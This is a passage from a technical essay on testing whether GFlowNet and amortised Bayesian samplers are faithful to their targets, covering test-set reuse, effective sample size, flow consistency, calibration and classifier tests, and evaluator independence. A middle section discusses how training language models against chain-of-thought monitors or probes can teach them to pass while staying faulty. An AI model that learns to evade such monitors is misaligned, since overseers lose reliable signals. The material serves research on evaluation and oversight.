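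A GFlowNet that learns flows also implicitly predicts each object's reward, as the flow into the object multiplied by the probability of stopping there. Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks on trajectories from fixed collections of objects and tested them on withheld graphs. The predicted rewards were reasonable even when the sampling probabilities were badly wrong, so the choice of test matters. On the two harder tasks, on-policy training gave better sampling probabilities, while uniform sampling gave better reward predictions.

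The error in the predicted log-reward is the detailed-balance residual for the final step, so a network that samples badly could pass a held-out test that examines only that step. The residual over the complete trajectory is better to measure because it includes all the earlier choices. The mismatch between reward prediction and sampling depends on the task, since networks trained on fixed collections learned adequate sampling probabilities on grids and sequences.

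### How a test set wears out

A held-out set stops being held out once people use it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all faulty and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, so a developer who tests all 20 will probably find one that passes and report a faulty sampler as faithful.

The simplest remedy is to use the test set once, on a checkpoint chosen in some other way. If that isn't practical, the developer can retest the winner on fresh draws. A faulty winner would have a 10% chance of passing again, which lowers the overall risk to about 9%. Giving each of the 20 checkpoints its own fresh draws in the first round would not help, because 0.88 already assumes that the results are independent.

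Correcting for the number of tests also raises the limit only slightly in the certificate of Lei and colleagues. Dividing α by 20 raises it from 0.113 to 0.119, and the 95% confidence then covers all 20 checkpoints together. Their training algorithm recomputes the certificate repeatedly and stops when the certificate falls below a chosen value. The theorem's confidence level is for a single test, so this monitoring needs a correction too.

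Developers often look at the result, adjust the training and test again on the same trajectories, which is worse than testing a fixed list. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes that the holder of the test data return only "pass" or "fail". If development stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the developers could have written down their whole sequence of attempts in advance. The correction for 20 tests is then still valid, even though each attempt depended on the result of the last. It stops being valid if the tester also tells them which trajectories had the worst residuals. That information is the most useful for fixing the sampler, so a test set that has supplied it should become training data.

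*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a more elaborate method, Thresholdout, which allows many numerical answers while keeping the held-out data hidden from the analyst. For each question, it compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and counts that answer against a fixed limit. It stops answering when it reaches the limit.

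Using Thresholdout on balance residuals would require two changes. Thresholdout needs bounded quantities, so it should estimate the share of trajectories whose residual exceeds c instead of the mean of h². It also assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution. Training trajectories from a shifting μ violate that assumption, so a second, open set of target-side draws would have to replace them.

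If simulation supplies the target-side draws, these methods aren't needed for long, because a new test set requires a few thousand simulations and one pass through the network for each. Researchers are mainly tempted to reuse a test set when its draws came from weeks of Markov chain sampling or from a short list of known solutions.

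## Measures of faithfulness the sampler was not trained on

Drawing held-out trajectories from the target changes only one input to the training loss. The loss also depends on the reward, the backward policy and the learned constants (Z_θ, or every flow under detailed balance), and a test that uses the same inputs can miss the same errors. For example, if the code computes R(x) wrongly, a sampler can match the wrong rewards perfectly and pass any test that relies on them. The value of a second measure therefore depends on which of these inputs it shares with the loss, and some popular measures share nearly all of them.

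### Importance weights are residuals in another form

Statisticians often judge a sampler by its importance weights, which correct for the difference between the distribution the samples came from and the target. For a trajectory τ that ends in x, the weight is R(x) P_B(τ|x) / P_F(τ). Rearranging the definition of the residual gives

R(x) P_B(τ|x) / P_F(τ) = Z_θ exp(−h(τ)).

Knowing Z_θ lets us convert a weight into a residual and back. Any statistic computed from the weights of the sampler's own trajectories could therefore also be computed from their residuals and Z_θ.

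The most common such statistic is the effective sample size (ESS). As a fraction of n samples, it is the square of the summed weights divided by n times the sum of the squared weights. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1/n when one weight dominates.

The collapsed four-hypothesis sampler gives A and B the same weight, about 2, so a batch without C or D has an ESS of 1. A single C, with a weight of 2 million, would reduce the ESS of a batch of 1,000 to about 0.001, but few batches contain one. The half-trained network with three pairs of causes has an ESS of 0.97. The collapsed sampler therefore usually has a higher ESS than the half-trained network, even though its TV is 0.5 and the network's is 0.06.

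The same thing happens with real networks. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* reports trained samplers that reached two of eight modes and missed 78–87% of the target's probability, but still had an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97. A sampler built to copy one mode exactly had an ESS of about 0.99 and missed 87% of the probability. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) notes that ESS computed from the model's own samples may not fully capture mode collapse.

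### Bounds on log Z from both sides

The average log-weight over the sampler's trajectories is a lower bound on log Z, the GFlowNet version of the ELBO. It equals log Z minus the KL divergence of the sampler's trajectory distribution from the target's. By the identity above, it also equals log Z_θ minus the average on-policy residual. For the collapsed sampler it is log 2 (0.69), while the true log Z is log 4 (1.39). A perfect sampler for a problem with only two hypotheses would also give 0.69, so someone who doesn't know Z can't detect the fault from this value.

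Averaging the same log-weight over target-side trajectories gives the evidence upper bound (EUBO), which equals log Z plus the KL divergence in the other direction. Half of the target-side trajectories end in C or D, where the log-weight is 14.5, so the average is 7.60. This value alone doesn't show the fault either, since log Z could be 7.60. The fault shows only in the gap between the lower bound of 0.69 and the upper bound of 7.60, because the two bounds would be equal if the sampler were faithful.

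*Beyond ELBOs* (2024) recommends the upper bound as a test for mode collapse. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) reports both the upper and lower bounds, and warns that a sampler can have a high lower bound even after collapsing to a few modes.

The gap of 6.9 is the same symmetric KL divergence calculated from the difference between the average residuals, so the bounds add nothing for someone who already has that value. The two bounds differ from the training loss only in where half their trajectories come from, and they still rely on the same reward and P_B.

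A tester with an independent estimate of Z can compare it with the plain average of the sampler's weights. For the collapsed sampler, that average is about 2 in nearly every batch, half of the true value, so the tester would correctly conclude that half of the target is missing. But the comparison fails when a sampler reaches the whole target in the wrong proportions. If the four probabilities were 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the expected weight would be exactly 4 despite a TV of 0.3. ESS would help here because it would fall to 0.64.

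*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* shows that these blind spots are general. On twelve samplers built to reach every mode, the comparison of normalising constants showed nothing missing, although up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong modes. Both failures also occurred on one target with 32 modes, in two versions of a neural architecture whose only known difference was a gradient-clipping setting. One version reached a single mode and the other reached all 32 in the wrong proportions, but they underproduced almost the same share of the target's probability (0.57 and 0.56).

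### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), the metric that exposed the FL and LED samplers with free terminal flows, doesn't require the unknown Z. da Silva and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from a fixed policy and keep the finished objects. They used 32 batches of up to 128 objects.
2. Find the probability with which the sampler produces each object.
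3. Divide these probabilities by their total over the batch, so that they sum to 1, and do the same with the rewards.
4. Compute the TV between the two resulting distributions.
5. Average over the batches.

In the example with three pairs of causes, the network produces ab and ac with probabilities 0.54 and 0.34. Within a batch of just these two, the network's shares are 0.61 and 0.39, while the rewards of 6 and 3 give target shares of 0.67 and 0.33, so the TV is 0.053. The other two possible batches of two give 0.039 and 0.011. FCS is the average of the three TVs, 0.034, while the true TV is 0.06. FCS and the true TV are on different scales unless the batch contains every object, so FCS is better for ranking samplers than for estimating their error.

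The rank correlation between FCS and the true TV was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences on the tasks where da Silva and colleagues could compute both. FCS was up to 1,000 times faster to compute. They also proved that FCS is zero exactly when the TV is zero, provided every subset of the chosen size has some chance of being drawn as a batch.

The second step takes the most work when an object has many building orders. Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, estimate the object's probability by drawing several orders from P_B and averaging P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|x). The estimate is right on average but can be poor if P_B rarely generates the orders that the sampler uses. Suppose the sampler produces an object with probability 0.3, always by the same order, and P_B gives that order a probability of 1%. Ten draws from P_B will miss the order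 nine times in ten and return an estimate of about zero. If one draw includes it, the estimate is 3, which is impossible for a probability. FCS doesn't use Z_θ, but the backward policy can still make its probability estimates inaccurate in this way.

A larger limitation comes from the first step, because FCS can miss errors in hypotheses that don't appear in its batches. Henrique and Mesquita, in *Streaming, Distributed, and Asynchronous Amortized Inference*, define FCS with batches from an exploratory policy, normally the learned policy with some random steps. If the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler supplied all 4,096 trajectories without random steps, there would be a 99.6% chance that none ended in C or D. In that case, every batch would contain only A and B, which the sampler produces in the right ratio, and FCS would be zero. Random steps solve the problem here, since one step reaches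 any hypothesis, but they may not when objects take 20 steps to build.

The published error bound has the same weakness. At 95% confidence, the TV is at most the measured FCS plus two terms. The first depends on the number of batches. It is 0.43 for 32 batches, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,400 batches. The second depends on how much the sampler and the target can disagree about a batch's total probability, which nobody can compute on a large problem. For the four hypotheses in batches of two, the second term is 0.5, as large as the TV itself.

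The easiest improvement is to add objects from another source, such as draws from the target or planted solutions. Adding C to a batch with A and B raises that batch's total variation distance from 0 to 0.33.

### Calibration and coverage tests

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests a sampler without using the residual or the reward. It uses the same simulated pairs that supply exact posterior draws, each consisting of a true hypothesis and its data. The tester picks a numerical property, such as the number of edges in a graph. For each dataset, the sampler returns, say, 99 hypotheses, and the tester finds the rank of the true hypothesis among them by that property. If the sampler is faithful, the true hypothesis and the samples come from the same posterior, so over many repetitions every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The tester plots the ranks in a histogram and tests whether it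 is flat.

Ranking the true graph among the samples by some property can reveal a hypothesis that the sampler never returns. Suppose the data can't settle whether A causes B or B causes A, and the sampler always returns the first. Let the property be 1 if A causes B and 0 otherwise, with ties broken at random. In about half of the simulations, B causes A in the true graph, which therefore ranks 0, below all 99 samples. A faithful sampler would produce that rank in only 1 of 100 simulations on average, so a few dozen simulations are enough to detect the fault.

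SBC also tests the reward code, provided the simulator was written separately. If the likelihood code is wrong, the sampler learns the wrong posterior, and the error can show up in the ranks even if every residual is zero.

SBC is most practical for networks that accept new datasets. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for amortised inference, makes it a routine check for these networks.

A sampler can pass SBC by ignoring the data. If it always draws from the prior, its samples have the same distribution as the true hypothesis, so the true hypothesis's rank among them is uniform for any property of the hypothesis alone. *Posterior SBC* (2025) describes this failure and the standard remedy, which is to rank the hypotheses by how well they predict the simulated data. The true hypothesis usually predicts the data simulated from it better than draws from the prior do, so its ranks are mostly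 high rather than uniform.

Testing one property at a time can also miss wrong combinations. Suppose a machine has four parts, and the faulty pair is equally likely to be ab or cd. A sampler that returns ac and bd equally often gives each part the correct 50% chance of being faulty, so SBC on the four parts finds no error. But it never returns a correct pair, so its TV is 1. *Coverage is not enough* (2026), a study of inference in cosmology, warns that SBC can be insensitive to errors in the full structure of a posterior, particularly in high dimensions.

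Coverage tests assess the whole hypothesis instead. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes two of them. Expected coverage collects the hypotheses with the highest probability under the sampler until they hold a given share of its total probability, then checks that the true hypothesis is among them in that same share of cases. TARP (Tests of Accuracy with Random Points) picks a random reference point and counts how many samples are closer to it than the true hypothesis is. It needs a measure of distance but not the sampler's probabilities, so it works even when those are hard to compute. A sampler that returns the prior passes expected coverage, and it also passes TARP if the reference points don't depend on the data.

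All these tests use simulated datasets, whereas a posterior predictive check uses the real one. The tester draws hypotheses from the sampler, simulates new data from each, and checks whether the real data look typical of the simulated data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a failure can mean either bad inference or a wrong simulator, and that passing doesn't guarantee good inference. In the example of A and B, both causal graphs predict the same observations, so a sampler that omitted one of them would still pass.

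### Classifier two-sample tests

If target-side draws are available, the tester can train a classifier to tell them apart from the sampler's output, then measure its accuracy on held-out draws, with equal numbers of each kind. Accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the distributions differ. It also gives a lower limit on the TV, because no classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time. For the collapsed sampler, the best classifier labels C and D as target draws and A and B as sampler draws. It is right 75% of the time, which matches the TV of 0.5.

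The classifier test uses no residuals, no P_B and no learned constants. If the target-side draws come from simulation, it doesn't use the reward code either. Its weakness is that an accuracy near 50% can result from either a faithful sampler or a bad classifier.

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) reduces this dependence on the classifier by ranking the classifier's score for each sampler draw among its scores for fresh target draws. If the two distributions are equal, these ranks are uniform however bad the classifier is, so the false alarm rate stays at the chosen level. A classifier with accuracy close to 50% can still reveal a difference if it tends to score one kind of draw higher.

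The tests were compared on a gravitational-lensing problem, in which a sampler reconstructs 16-by-16 images of galaxies. A growing amount of bias was mixed into an otherwise exact sampler, and the number of times each test rejected it was counted. A test that could not detect the bias would reject the sampler about 5% of the time.

| Test | Rejections at 70% of the full bias | Rejections at full bias |
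|---|---|---|
| SBC | 6% | 6% |
| TARP | 6% | 24% |
| Kernel two-sample test (MMDFuse) | 18% | 28% |
| Ordinary classifier test | 76% | 100% |
| Conformal classifier test, 50 target draws per rank | 98% | 100% |

SBC and TARP did badly even though they used 200 samples per dataset and the classifier tests used one. The conformal test was also more robust than the ordinary test when the researchers degraded the classifier by mixing its parameters with random ones. At 80% random, it still rejected the fully biased sampler 86% of the time, versus 40% for the ordinary test. At 95% random, neither test was useful.

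Classifier tests don't always do this well. In *CoLT*, Chen, Bansal and Scott (2025) used a posterior concentrated on a thin tree-shaped curve and simulated a faulty sampler by adding a little noise to correct samples. The ordinary classifier test never detected the smaller amount of noise they highlighted, and detected a larger amount only 6.5% of the time. Their method, which searches for the region where the two distributions differ most, detected the smaller amount 88% of the time and the larger amount every time. The same three researchers wrote both papers, and each paper introduces the test that performs best in it, so the rankings call for some caution. But SBC and TARP scored low in both studies, which is a good reason not to rely on calibration alone.

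### Tests that need only samples and the reward

A Stein discrepancy is useful when no samples from the target are available. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) explains that it can test samples against a distribution known only up to its normalising constant. The method uses a family of functions whose average under the target is zero. Building them requires only the gradient of log R, which does not depend on Z. The discrepancy is the largest average that any of these functions has over the sampler's output. In the kernel version, this maximum has a simple formula involving pairs of samples, and a bootstrap (repeated random reweighting of the samples) gives the threshold for rejection. For discrete objects, ratios between the rewards of neighbouring objects replace the gradient.

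Relying on the gradient also causes the blind spot, because the gradient inside one mode barely depends on how much probability another mode holds. *Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) uses a target made of two equal normal distributions whose centres are four standard deviations apart. At the centre of one, the other changes the gradient by only about 0.001. *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) includes experiments on mixtures of five normal distributions with the right components in the wrong proportions. The tests detected the error when the components overlapped, but the discrepancy shrank as they moved apart. The discrete version could detect that a sampler had lost C if C were a neighbour of A, but perhaps not if many low-reward objects lay between them.

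*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* proposes looking for missing modes directly. Its check climbs to peaks of the reward from many random starting points, estimates each peak's probability from its height and curvature, and compares the estimate with the share of the sampler's output nearest to that peak. On a target with 32 modes, it estimated the missing probability to within about 0.001, using 2.7% of the compute needed to train the sampler. The check requires second derivatives of the log-reward, so it doesn't apply directly to graphs or molecules built from discrete pieces.

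The search can fail without any sign that it has. In one case it found the same four of eight modes with two different numbers of starting points, so the result looked stable, but the estimate was wrong by 0.29. The paper also proves that no method can rule out missing probability using a finite number of reward evaluations, because a narrow peak could always lie far from every point it has checked. Similarly, someone who has evaluated a million of 10¹⁶ molecules can't rule out that one of the rest has a larger reward than all the others together, unless they know something else about R.

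### Choosing a measure

The table lists what each measure takes from the training loss. "Trajectories" means the sampler's own.

| Measure | What the tester needs | Shared with the loss | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESS or the lower bound on log Z | Nothing extra | Trajectories, reward, P_B | Lost hypotheses |
| Average weight against a separate Z | An independent estimate of Z | Trajectories, reward, P_B | Wrong proportions |
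| Both bounds on log Z | Target-side draws | Half the trajectories, reward, P_B | Hypotheses too rare to appear in the draws |
| FCS | Batches of objects | Reward, usually P_B, often trajectories | Objects that never enter a batch |
| SBC and coverage | A simulator and a sampler that accepts new data | Nothing, if the simulator is separate code | Ignored data, wrong combinations, faults on the real dataset |
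| Classifier test | Target-side draws | Nothing, if the draws are simulated | Differences the classifier can't learn |
| Stein discrepancy | Gradients or neighbouring rewards | Trajectories, reward | Wrong proportions between distant modes |
| Mode search | Second derivatives of log R | Trajectories, reward | Modes the search doesn't reach |

When a simulator exists and the network accepts new datasets, SBC on the likelihood and a classifier test work well together because they fail for different reasons and neither uses the residual. For a discrete problem with one fixed reward, FCS is usually the most practical option, run on batches that include objects the sampler did not generate. ESS adds very little evidence of faithfulness when the on-policy loss is already low.

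### When a separate measure becomes a loss

A measure that works well is an obvious training target. This has already happened in amortised Bayesian inference, where a network learns to produce a posterior for any dataset, usually from simulated pairs of hypotheses and data. Bayes' rule gives a check that this training doesn't use. For a given dataset, prior times likelihood divided by posterior is the same for every hypothesis. If the ratio computed with the network's posterior varies between hypotheses, that posterior is wrong.

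In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) add the variance of the log-ratio to the training loss. Computing this variance doesn't require knowing the true hypothesis, so they can train on real data. In a test with normal distributions, a network trained only on simulations failed on data far from its training set, and adding as few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved it. In a model of air traffic from 15 European countries, training on real data from eight of them brought the estimates close to those of a standard MCMC program for all countries but one.

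This loss is closely related to the balance loss. When a hypothesis has only one building order, the log-ratio is log Z_θ − h, so its variance is the variance of h. This equals the mean of h² when Z_θ is set to minimize that mean on the same draws. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) cites earlier variance-based losses for samplers as examples of the same idea. Self-consistency is therefore a separate measure for a network trained only on simulations, but not for a GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance.

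It also has the same coverage problem. Mishra and colleagues prove that if the draws can reach everything the posterior allows, only the true posterior minimises the loss, but in their experiments they draw from the network's current posterior. For the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler, the variance is 0.0002 on its own draws and 48 on uniform draws.

Once the loss includes the variance, low variance on the training data is no longer independent evidence that the network is right. Mishra and colleagues instead compared the network's results with exact posteriors and with MCMC, neither of which they had used for training.

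The risk is greater when the network must also learn the likelihood. Mishra and colleagues point out that the variance is then zero if the network returns the prior for every dataset and treats all data as equally likely under every hypothesis. They therefore combine the variance with a loss on simulated pairs, which penalises that solution. SBC on properties of the hypothesis alone would not detect the problem, because a sampler that returns the prior passes. A classifier trained on pairs of hypotheses and data could detect it, because the network's hypotheses would be unrelated to the data paired with them.

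## Independent evaluators and how independent they are

A measure of faithfulness loses most of its value as evidence once it enters the training loss. But a test isn't necessarily weak just because training could easily defeat it. The researcher Matt MacDermott gave an example in March 2025 that shows why. It is retold in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about monitors that read a language model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT).

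### Filtering with a test and training on it

MacDermott supposes that a developer has a list of training ideas, and that one in ten produces a good model. The developer also has a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the parameters of any bad model that fails would let it pass without making it good.

Suppose the developer trains 100 models, ten of them good, and uses the test only to discard failures. About nine of the good models pass, and so do about nine of the 90 bad ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss, making the small change is the easiest way to remove the penalty. Nearly all the bad models then pass, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. MacDermott considers this second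 result likely but not certain, because it depends on the path that training takes.

Only 10% of bad models pass the test when their training had nothing to do with it. Once training pushes models towards passing, the same test has a different error rate.

Each training run of a sampler is a draw from the pool of possible runs, and an outside check filters those draws. Suppose a sampler for a problem with millions of hypotheses has lost half of the target's probability, and the check is whether it gives about the right weight to ten objects drawn from the target. If no run has used those ten objects, the faulty sampler has only about one chance in 1,000 of passing. A developer could defeat the check by training on them, which would leave the sampler wrong about nearly everything else it had lost. The on-policy balance loss is the least independent check, because training pushes it down in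 every run.

### When retries are harmless

In MacDermott's example, 18% of models pass, so a developer who keeps training new ones until one passes needs between five and six attempts on average. If the runs are independent and the failures don't influence later runs, the first model to pass is a random draw from the models that pass, and it has the same 50% chance of being good however many attempts it took.

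However, this assumes the developer knows that one idea in ten works. Real runs share code, architecture and reward, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a training recipe is equally likely to work 20% of the time or to never work. The first run has a 10% chance of producing a good sampler, and a pass raises that to 50%, as before. But if the first ten runs fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%, because ten failures suggest that the recipe never works. Developers should therefore report how many runs failed before the one that passed.

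Retries become optimisation when the developer adjusts each run in response to the last failure. If the check shows that the sampler missed the seventh of the ten objects, the developer might add similar objects to the replay buffer. The next run could then pass without recovering the rest of the lost half. Other adjustments, such as broader exploration, might fix the underlying fault. But if the adjustments did nothing but raise the pass rate of bad samplers from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing sampler is good would fall from 50% to 17%.

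Most machine-learning research falls between independent retries and direct training on the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies an AI research agent that edits a training script, trains a model and uses its validation score to choose the next edit. The gap between the final validation score and true performance can in principle be large, and the paper examines what keeps it small in ordinary research. Mechanisms such as Thresholdout can limit the gap. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that with one such mechanism, the data required grows only polylogarithmically with the number of adaptive questions, instead of linearly.

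### Weak tests and useful training signals

One objection to MacDermott's argument is that its numbers are generous. If only one idea in 100 works, and good models are twice as likely as bad ones to pass, filtering raises the chance of a good model from 1% to 2%. MacDermott accepts this. For a sampler that has lost half of its target, some tests are much stronger than this, such as the ten draws from the target, and others are even weaker, such as the effective sample size.

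Critics have also replied that ordinary training losses already contain many proxies for what the developer wants, so the useful question is which ones to hold back. The essay quotes Neel Nanda making a similar point, that everything in model training applies optimisation pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely good models are to pass than bad ones. Training on the test usually lowers this ratio, but it can raise the initial odds. If it raised the share of good models from 10% to 60%, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being good even if every model passed, compared with the 50% that filtering alone gave.

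This can easily happen with samplers. In the chain of 100 states, on-policy training was very slow to find the reward at the far end. Someone who already knew about that reward could hold it back as a test, and would correctly reject the early networks. But training on trajectories that reach the far end would be more useful, since it would address the main fault directly. A low residual there would then be poor evidence that the network had found everything else. A user with several known solutions can train on some and test on the others, preferably choosing test solutions from a different part of the space.

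The essay likewise recommends dividing proxies between training and evaluation. It adds that how held out a proxy is depends on how strongly its failures correlate with those of the proxies used in training. In one example, developers train a language model against a frozen probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A new probe trained afterwards will probably still work. If developers kept retraining the probe during training, the model might end up with no representation that any similar probe could read.

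### What an evaluator may share with the sampler

An evaluator can be a test, a model or a team, and it can share several things with the sampler:

- **Reward model.** In the molecule project that replaced docking simulations with a neural network, an evaluator that used the same network would approve of any molecule the network overrated.
- **Data.** If the test objects come from the sampler's replay buffer, the evaluator has no examples from the modes that the sampler never found.
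- **Initial weights.** An evaluator fine-tuned from a copy of the sampler begins with the same internal representations, so it may fail to separate the same hypotheses.
- **Architecture.** If a standard graph neural network can't distinguish two graphs, a second GFlowNet built on the same type of network would fail in the same way.
- **Developers.** The free terminal flow passed from FL to LED in reused code. A team can also write the same misunderstanding into its sampler and its test.

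Shared errors matter most when combining several tests. Suppose a sampler has a 10% chance of being good and passes two tests, each right 90% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, the first pass raises the chance to 50% and the second raises it to 90%. If the tests always make the same errors, the chance stays at 50% after the second pass.

Researchers have measured where real evaluators fall between these extremes, though mostly for language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

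n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of votes above about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product labels, got 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

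Changing the developer or the random seed may not make evaluators much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.36–0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed. Three frontier models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of one frontier model and one small open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. But a majority vote of the three frontier models was slightly more accurate than a vote of a mixed panel (93.3% versus 91.5%), so independence can't fully make up for lower accuracy.

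The table applies some of these correlations to the two tests of a sampler, on the assumption that each correlation is the same for good and bad samplers.

| Correlation between the tests' errors | Bad samplers that pass both | Chance that a sampler passing both is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.07 | 1.6% | 85% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 68% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 61% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% |

The correlations for sampler tests could be quite different from those for language models, and an average can hide correlated errors on the fault that matters. The effective sample size and the lower bound on log Z both tend to miss lost modes, so passing both is hardly better evidence against that fault than passing one, even if their errors on other faults are unrelated. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could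 fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. For samplers, a tester could deliberately build faulty networks on a problem small enough to compute the TV exactly, then count how many pass both tests. Of 200 faulty networks, about two would pass both if the errors were independent, and about 12 if the correlation were 0.56. Sorting the results by type of fault would show which types both tests miss.

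A test can lose its independence even when it is kept out of the loss. In preliminary experiments with one language model, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one monitor sometimes weakened another that was never used in training. Developers can also accidentally train against a property they meant to hold out, as Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

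### A second sampler that searches for large residuals

An evaluator can also search for the trajectories on which a sampler is most wrong. Several research groups have built second samplers that do this, but use them to improve training.

Malek and colleagues train an auxiliary GFlowNet with the reward R + λL, where L is the main network's loss on a trajectory and λ is the weight on that loss. In each round, both networks generate trajectories. The main network's losses on the auxiliary's trajectories are used to calculate the auxiliary's rewards, and the main network then trains on both sets of trajectories.

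For the collapsed four-hypothesis sampler with λ = 1, the auxiliary's reward is 1 each for A and B, and 192 each for C and D. A well-trained auxiliary would therefore produce C or D 99.5% of the time, although the main sampler almost never reaches them.

In one experiment, the networks had to generate balanced sequences of brackets. There are 1,430 such sequences of length 16. In 16,000 samples, a network trained on its own trajectories produced 23 of them, and one trained with the auxiliary produced 1,425. At length 48, the counts were 54 and 7,553. At length 24, however, the network without the auxiliary produced about twice as many as the one with it, so the auxiliary doesn't always help.

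Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive teachers for amortized samplers*, call the main network the student and the second one the teacher. The teacher's reward weights a squared residual 20 times as heavily when the student underproduces the trajectory as when it overproduces it. The teacher's reward also includes the original reward, raised to a chosen power. Including the original reward is useful for testing too, because it steers the search away from large residuals that hardly affect the total variation distance (TV).

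In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia and colleagues object that loss-guided searches can spend too much time on regions the main network already fits well. Their explorer aims to sample only objects whose implied reward, Z_θ times the probability that the main network produces them, is below a chosen multiple of their true reward. If the explorer samples these objects in proportion to R and has a residual of zero on every trajectory, its learned constant equals their total reward. For the collapsed sampler, with a multiple of one half, the objects are C and D and the constant is 2. Adding the main sampler's Z_θ of 2 gives the true Z of 4, which shows that the main sampler is missing half of the target. An explorer that had collapsed onto C would give a constant of 1 and underestimate the missing reward.

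All three methods train the main sampler on what the second sampler finds. Raykov and Veiga describe such methods as changing where the training data come from. This training can improve the main sampler, but it makes a later search of the same kind weaker evidence that the sampler is faithful, because the remaining faults are more likely to be ones that such a search tends to miss.

A tester who reserves the samples that the second sampler finds for testing would first freeze the main sampler. Freezing it also makes the search easier, because the second sampler's reward then stays fixed instead of changing as the main sampler learns. Kim, Choi and colleagues describe this changing reward as a significant challenge when the two samplers are trained together.

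Anyone can recompute the residual of a trajectory that the second sampler finds, so nobody has to trust that sampler. A single trajectory with a residual of −13.8 refutes a claim that every residual is below 0.05 in absolute value, however the tester found it. But these trajectories aren't random draws from the target, so their average residual doesn't estimate the tested sampler's overall error. They also can't be used as the target-side draws in the certificate of Lei and colleagues.

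A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the second sampler may have missed a fault. The tester can estimate how often this happens by training copies of the main sampler to avoid known regions, then running the search on each copy. If the search finds 18 of 20 of these planted gaps, a sampler with a gap of this kind has roughly a 10% chance of passing. Assuming that faithful samplers almost always pass, a clean search multiplies the odds that the sampler is faithful by about ten, which raises a 10% chance to 53%. Natural gaps may be harder to find than planted ones, because they tend to occur in regions that were seldom visited in training, and a second network with the same architecture and starting policy may seldom visit them either.

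If the developer repairs the sampler by training it on what the search found, testing it again requires a new search, preferably with newly initialised weights. If the original training already included loss-guided search, the tester should use a different kind. One option is to follow the novelty signal used in sibling-augmented GFlowNets, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues describe in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*. This signal measures how badly one network predicts the output of another, randomly initialised network, and the error tends to be large in unfamiliar regions. Malek and colleagues criticise novelty signals for leading to regions that the main network already handles correctly through generalisation. Visiting those regions wastes training time, but this matters less in a test, where a search that doesn't follow the main network's loss is less likely to miss the same regions as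 that network.

The second sampler can still share the first one's errors in the other parts of the residual. In the design of Kim, Choi and colleagues, the teacher and student use the same building steps, backward policy and underlying reward. If the code miscounts interchangeable atoms or the reward model gives a molecule too high a reward, the residual can be zero on every trajectory the teacher could find. Detecting those errors requires a separately written implementation or new measurements of the reward.

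## Residuals as evidence in a safety argument

How much a hidden fault matters depends on what people use the sampler for. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2025, is developing Scientist AI, a proposed system in which a trained approximation to a Bayesian posterior would help decide whether other AI systems may act. Its core is a non-agentic predictor, which estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. As a guardrail, the predictor would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and separate code would block the action if the estimate were too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, so the safety argument still concerns a design.

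### Three papers with different requirements

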